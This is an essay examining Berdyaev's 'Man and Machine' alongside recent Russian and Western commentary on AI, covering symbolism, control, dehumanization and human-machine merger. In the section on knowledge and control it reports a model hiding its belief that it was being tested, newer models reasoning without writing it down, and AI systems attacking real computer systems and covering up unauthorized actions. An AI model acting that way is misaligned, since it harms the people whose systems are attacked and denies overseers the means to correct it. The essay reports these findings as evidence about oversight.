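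Trimble wants people to stand "shoulder to shoulder" with their machines and work towards a purpose higher than comfort. Fedorov had such a purpose in the resurrection of the dead, and Trimble thinks a follower of Fedorov would welcome much of AI. He finds Fedorov's plans ludicrous but admires the principle, and he admits that modern societies have no agreed purpose to replace them. He says that AI built on Fedorov's principles would be no threat, because it would have life and love at its centre. That does not follow, because people with an excellent purpose may still build a machine that does something else.

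### Where the essay fits digital technology badly

Trimble recommends the essay but criticises it harshly. He writes that on the surface it reviews opinions that popularisers such as Spengler had already covered, and that Berdyaev seems not to know more serious work, including *Being and Time* and Paul Valéry's essay on the spread of recorded music and images. He finds the writing repetitive and hasty. He also thinks that signs of the developments Berdyaev seems to have foreseen, such as mass communication and weapons of mass destruction, were already visible in 1933.

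He also considers it cultural imperialism to make the Christian the model of humanity when China, Japan and India dominate information technology. He partly answers this objection himself by pointing out that the Indian emperor Ashoka and the Confucians also taught people to strive for something higher.

Trimble's objection about symbols matters most for AI. Berdyaev contrasts technology with older culture and writes that "technology as such is alien to symbolism". Trimble calls this naive because a technical medium carries ideas of its own and can consist entirely of systems that work through symbols. He concludes that Berdyaev falls far short of anticipating the digital age.

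Berdyaev can be partly defended, because he used "symbol" to mean an earthly sign of another, higher world, and computer code is not a symbol of that kind. But this defence does not support his claim that technology reflects nothing. A chatbot that learned from human writing reflects what people wrote, and the prejudices that Mamychev and Mordovtseva describe are one result. In this respect, the chatbot resembles the works of art that Berdyaev contrasted with machines.

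The contrast between organism and organisation runs into a similar difficulty, because Berdyaev's model of a mechanism was the clock. The developers of an AI system choose what it learns from and what the training rewards, but they do not set each of its behaviours in place as a clockmaker fits a wheel. The system is still an organisation in his sense, since it was made rather than born, but its makers' intentions are much harder to infer from it.

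### How much people know and control

Trimble disagrees with Harari, suggesting that "we know just about everything about AI", far more than we know about ourselves, and that we have "utter control over its sustenance and future". Recent research into how AI systems work internally contradicts the first claim. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that his team at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, which would have been pointless if people already understood them. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that can help with safety within about six to eighteen months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models.

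Part of the difficulty is that a model's internal states are long lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe these numbers in words and another to recover the numbers from the description, to check how much the description preserved. With this tool they found cases where a Claude model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Researchers can also read the reasoning that models write before answering, but Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

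Nick Cammarata is less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled networks and can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Even if he is right, researchers could understand most of the neurons and still not know why a whole system acted as it did.

The claim about control is half true. AI depends on people for its "sustenance", because they pay for the computers and decide which models to train. People have less control over what a model does once it is running. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Anthropic's researchers had to investigate why afterwards.

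Trimble's question about who is doing this and why is valid without either claim, because a company that builds and sells a system it only partly understands is still answerable for it. Harari's word "alien" is wrong about where AI came from, but it fairly describes how strange AI can be to its makers. Berdyaev wrote that the human spirit "is unable to master the technology he has created", but he still held human beings responsible for it.

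## Berdyaev in the Russian press and in online essays on AI

There are few clear cases of Russian journalists or church spokesmen citing Berdyaev on AI. Several commentators in 2026 warned of dehumanization and of people worshipping machines, sometimes in terms very close to those of Berdyaev's essay "Man and Machine", but they took their arguments from other thinkers or from Christian teaching in general. Some writing about the essay itself contains little about AI, including an unsigned piece on a Russian literary website and a 2026 article in a film journal.

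### Phones and films

In the online essay, which does not mention AI, a woman who works in construction responds to Berdyaev's "Man and Machine". She asks whether people are becoming dependent on their own inventions, and her main example is the mobile phone. She says new models come out every couple of months, and people chase them because they fear being left out or being alone with their thoughts. She compares these people to addicts who can make their own next dose.

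She quotes Berdyaev at length and fairly, including his statement that the main danger is not to the spirit and his condition that the spirit must unite with God. But she does not believe his dark picture of machines enslaving people. In her view, an inanimate object will never think for itself, and it would have to understand people before it could enslave them. This does not answer Berdyaev, who thought that people enslave themselves by putting machines first in their lives, as the addicts she describes do.

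She also disputes his claim that technical civilisation does not want to know the person, citing Mark Zuckerberg and Steve Jobs as strong individuals without whom there would be no technical progress. But Berdyaev had already made an exception for inventors and was worried about everybody else. As founders of vast technology companies, Zuckerberg and Jobs may also resemble his small group with technical secrets.

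Her angriest passage comes from a misunderstanding. Berdyaev wrote that Soviet "technical construction" was technically unremarkable and that only the spiritual attitude behind it was original. He meant the drive to industrialise, but she takes him to mean housing and replies that buyers still prefer an old Soviet brick block to a new building.

Nikitina (2026), a philosopher at Moscow's state film university, lists AI among the keywords of her article on technology and film, *Н. Бердяев об этико-эстетических аспектах феномена техники и кинематографа*, but otherwise mentions it only at the beginning and the end. Berdyaev wrote that the question of technology had become a question about the fate of humanity and culture, and she adds that the same is now true of AI. In her last paragraph she recommends rereading him while people argue about the dangers of using AI in film. She does not discuss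 any AI system or any film made with one.

Nikitina writes about Berdyaev's view of cinema. He saw it as evidence of modern technology's power to make things real, because it could show distant places that theatre could not. It could also address masses of people in every country. Nikitina therefore calls it a possible means of uniting humanity and recalls Leo Tolstoy's view that art unites people through shared feelings. But she points out that Leni Riefenstahl used the same power in her films to spread Nazi ideology.

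Cinema is a difficult case for Berdyaev's contrast between symbolic art and technology, because film is both. Nikitina says that technology has largely transformed art in cinema, but she does not ask whether the contrast still holds. AI-generated film would add to the difficulty, because the technology would invent the images as well as record and show them.

Her quotations come from the 1989 Moscow reprint and are generally sound, but she dates the essay to 1948, the year Berdyaev died, although he published it in 1933. She therefore places Heidegger's "The Question Concerning Technology" six years after it rather than about twenty. She also says Berdyaev remarked that scientists found it easier to create poison gas and the nuclear bomb than a cure for cancer or tuberculosis, but he could not have written this about the bomb in 1933, twelve years before the first one exploded.

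The wrong date also makes Berdyaev look less far-sighted than he was. Nikitina quotes his warning that peaceful scientists will soon be able to cause upheavals of a "cosmic character", along with his warning about the few who hold technical secrets. She presents this as if he already knew about the first nuclear explosions when he wrote it. He did live to hear of them, but he wrote the warning long before they happened.

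Elsewhere Nikitina overstates Berdyaev's pessimism, writing that he is sure people will be unable to cope with the energy they have put into their mechanisms. He says that they cannot master it now, but he leaves the future open. She later calls him very optimistic, because he hoped for a religious awakening. She also quotes the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who found Berdyaev's Christianity so centred on the human individual that it might amount to a new religion. If von Wright is right, Berdyaev is an awkward authority to cite for the Church's position on AI.

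### Is AI like a hammer?

The commentators of 2026 could have taken the ideas they share with Berdyaev from the Bible, without having read him. The teaching that God made humans in his image comes from Genesis, and the warning against worshipping what one has made is also biblical.

Sergei Perevezentsev, a historian at Moscow State University, blames people for the problems of AI. In *Профессор Перевезенцев: проблема ИИ не в технологиях, а в людях*, a short item for the state news site Vesti on 27 September, Karpenko (2026) quotes him as saying that a hammer will not kill anyone unless somebody is holding it. He says that people in a Swiss church confess to a computer program beneath the face of Christ, and that Americans have founded a church of AI. He thinks the underlying problem is that scientists cannot exercise moral control over their own actions and stop.

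He does not mention Berdyaev, who also wrote that the machine is not responsible for anything. But the comparison with a hammer leaves out Berdyaev's view that a mechanism has its own inertia and can change the people who use it, which a hammer hardly does.

Vakhtang Kipshidze, a spokesman for the Russian Orthodox Church, takes a position similar to Perevezentsev's in *В РПЦ усмотрели опасность в приписывании ИИ человеческих качеств*, a 7 July report by the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026). He says the Church sees no fundamental threat in AI as long as people use it responsibly as a tool. He sees danger in treating it as a person (*lichnost'*) or worshipping it as a superior mind, which he says some people already do. *Lichnost'* is Berdyaev's central term, but it is also the ordinary Russian word for a person, and Kipshidze does not name him either. Berdyaev might have found this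 position too complacent, since he complained about Christians who considered technology religiously neutral. He feared that people would cease to be persons, which could happen even if nobody mistook a machine for one.

Albert Naryshkin, a master's student at the Moscow diplomatic university MGIMO, had rejected the comparison with a hammer two months before Perevezentsev made it. In *Не поклониться цифре* ("Not to bow down to the digital"), which the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta published on 28 July, Naryshkin (2026) writes that modern technology no longer lies in the hand like a hammer or a pen. It is now part of medicine, schools, the army and family life, so he thinks people must also ask how it is changing them.

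His main claim is that a new form of life is emerging on earth, which he calls "technogenic" (produced by technology). He means the whole complex of data centres, power systems, communication networks, sensors and automated factories around AI. He argues that together they resemble an organism because they consume energy, process information, adapt through feedback, tend to expand, and alter the human environment. He does not think a neural network is alive in the biological sense.

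Much of this list would also fit a large city or the oil industry, so it does not show that AI in particular is coming to life. Naryshkin partly concedes this by calling the idea a philosophical model. He also says that technogenic intelligence becomes a form of life once it is aware of itself and can reproduce. AI does not yet meet that standard, since it still depends on people to build and power it.

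Berdyaev also thought machines were a new kind of being, but he insisted that they were not organisms. Naryshkin is closer to Lafitte, who compared the development of machines with the evolution of living things. Naryshkin also draws on two later thinkers. The Russian philosopher Vyacheslav Stepin called modern civilisation technogenic because it values producing new things above continuing tradition. Stepin also held that each civilisation has a cultural "matrix", a set of basic ideas about work, power, conscience and the like, which shapes the kind of people it produces. The Canadian theorist Marshall McLuhan argued that every new medium changes how people perceive and remember. Naryshkin adds that AI goes beyond earlier media because it imitates a person by answering questions and giving advice.

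Naryshkin concludes from this that AI could replace human criteria of meaning with machine criteria of efficiency. This would be technocracy in the sense of rule by technical standards, even if nobody intended it. He also describes AI as humanity's "shadow" rather than an alien mind, since developers make it from human language and culture. Trimble objected to Harari's word "alien" for a similar reason. Naryshkin fears that people will learn to see themselves as AI represents them, as sets of features, probabilities and risks. Berdyaev's warning about accepting the machine's image and likeness is very similar, but he proposed no institutions to limit the process, while Naryshkin wants legal, political and spiritual ones.

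### The human being as a copy of the machine

The historian Vardan Bagdasaryan (2026) comes even closer to the idea of the machine's image. In *Опасная метафора* ("A dangerous metaphor"), an interview in the nationalist weekly Zavtra on 3 December, he says that engineers once hoped to build artificial intelligence as a copy of the human being, and the plan now is to rebuild the human being as a copy of AI.

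He blames the term "artificial intelligence", which he considers a metaphor that gives a technical system a human quality. Once people accept it, they start to think of machines as human and of themselves as inferior machines. They may then want computer implants to keep up. He prefers the term "generative information technologies". A new name might make people more careful, but it would not change what the systems can do or remove employers' reasons for replacing workers with them.

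Bagdasaryan takes his account of the mind from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and a sequel twenty years later. Dreyfus questioned several assumptions behind early AI research, including that the brain works like a computer, that the mind calculates by following rules, and that rules can describe every human activity. Bagdasaryan says all three have failed because human thinking has emotional and spiritual levels that no algorithm can reproduce.

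Dreyfus's criticism was most effective against attempts to program intelligent behaviour by writing out its rules. The networks behind today's chatbots learn from examples, so they can perform many tasks for which nobody could have written the rules. They may still lack a soul, as Bagdasaryan maintains on the authority of the Abrahamic religions, but Dreyfus's argument does not establish that.

He uses the word *raschelovechivanie*, "dehumanization", for a decline that he believes is already measurable. He says people who talk to AI instead of each other forget how to deal with other people and become afraid of them. He also says that international school tests show falling knowledge and that teenagers ask chatbots for the multiplication table. AI could free people for creative work, but he thinks schools no longer educate creative people and managers find them inconvenient. Berdyaev also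 valued creativity highly and might have sympathised. But test scores alone cannot show that AI caused the decline, and they don't measure dehumanization in Berdyaev's sense, which is a spiritual state that could also affect people with excellent marks.

Bagdasaryan and Berdyaev disagree sharply about the Soviet Union. Bagdasaryan denies that the authorities persecuted cybernetics under Stalin. He says they only criticised Norbert Wiener's comparison of the mind with a machine, and so defended humanism. Berdyaev's essay had accused the same state of making a religion of the machine, so that part of it would not support Bagdasaryan's case.

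In *Предательство* ("Betrayal"), published by the political news agency APN on 5 October, Shabaeva (2026) writes about people who want to merge with machines. She begins with lines that the German philosopher Günther Anders used in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), about machines giving rise to ever more beautiful machines while only humans are born obsolete. She then quotes a 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Altman wrote that humans and machines had already begun to merge and that this was probably the best outcome for humanity, because two species that want the same thing will come into conflict. He thought people would otherwise be only a "biological bootloader" for AI (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one).

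Shabaeva contrasts this with governments' message to the public that AI will do the boring work and people will still make the decisions. She is certain that the plan to create humanity's successors will fail, but she thinks the attempt is already doing great harm. Her example is copyright law, which for decades made people pay for reusing a single photograph but did not stop companies from training neural networks on the work of artists and writers, who then became easier to replace than manual labourers. She calls going along with this, even by keeping silent, a betrayal of children.

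Berdyaev's warning that people could turn into "a different, non-human existence" would fit Shabaeva's argument against merging. He had little faith in revolts against technology, but she is objecting to some developers' goal, which people can reject without giving up the machines they already have.
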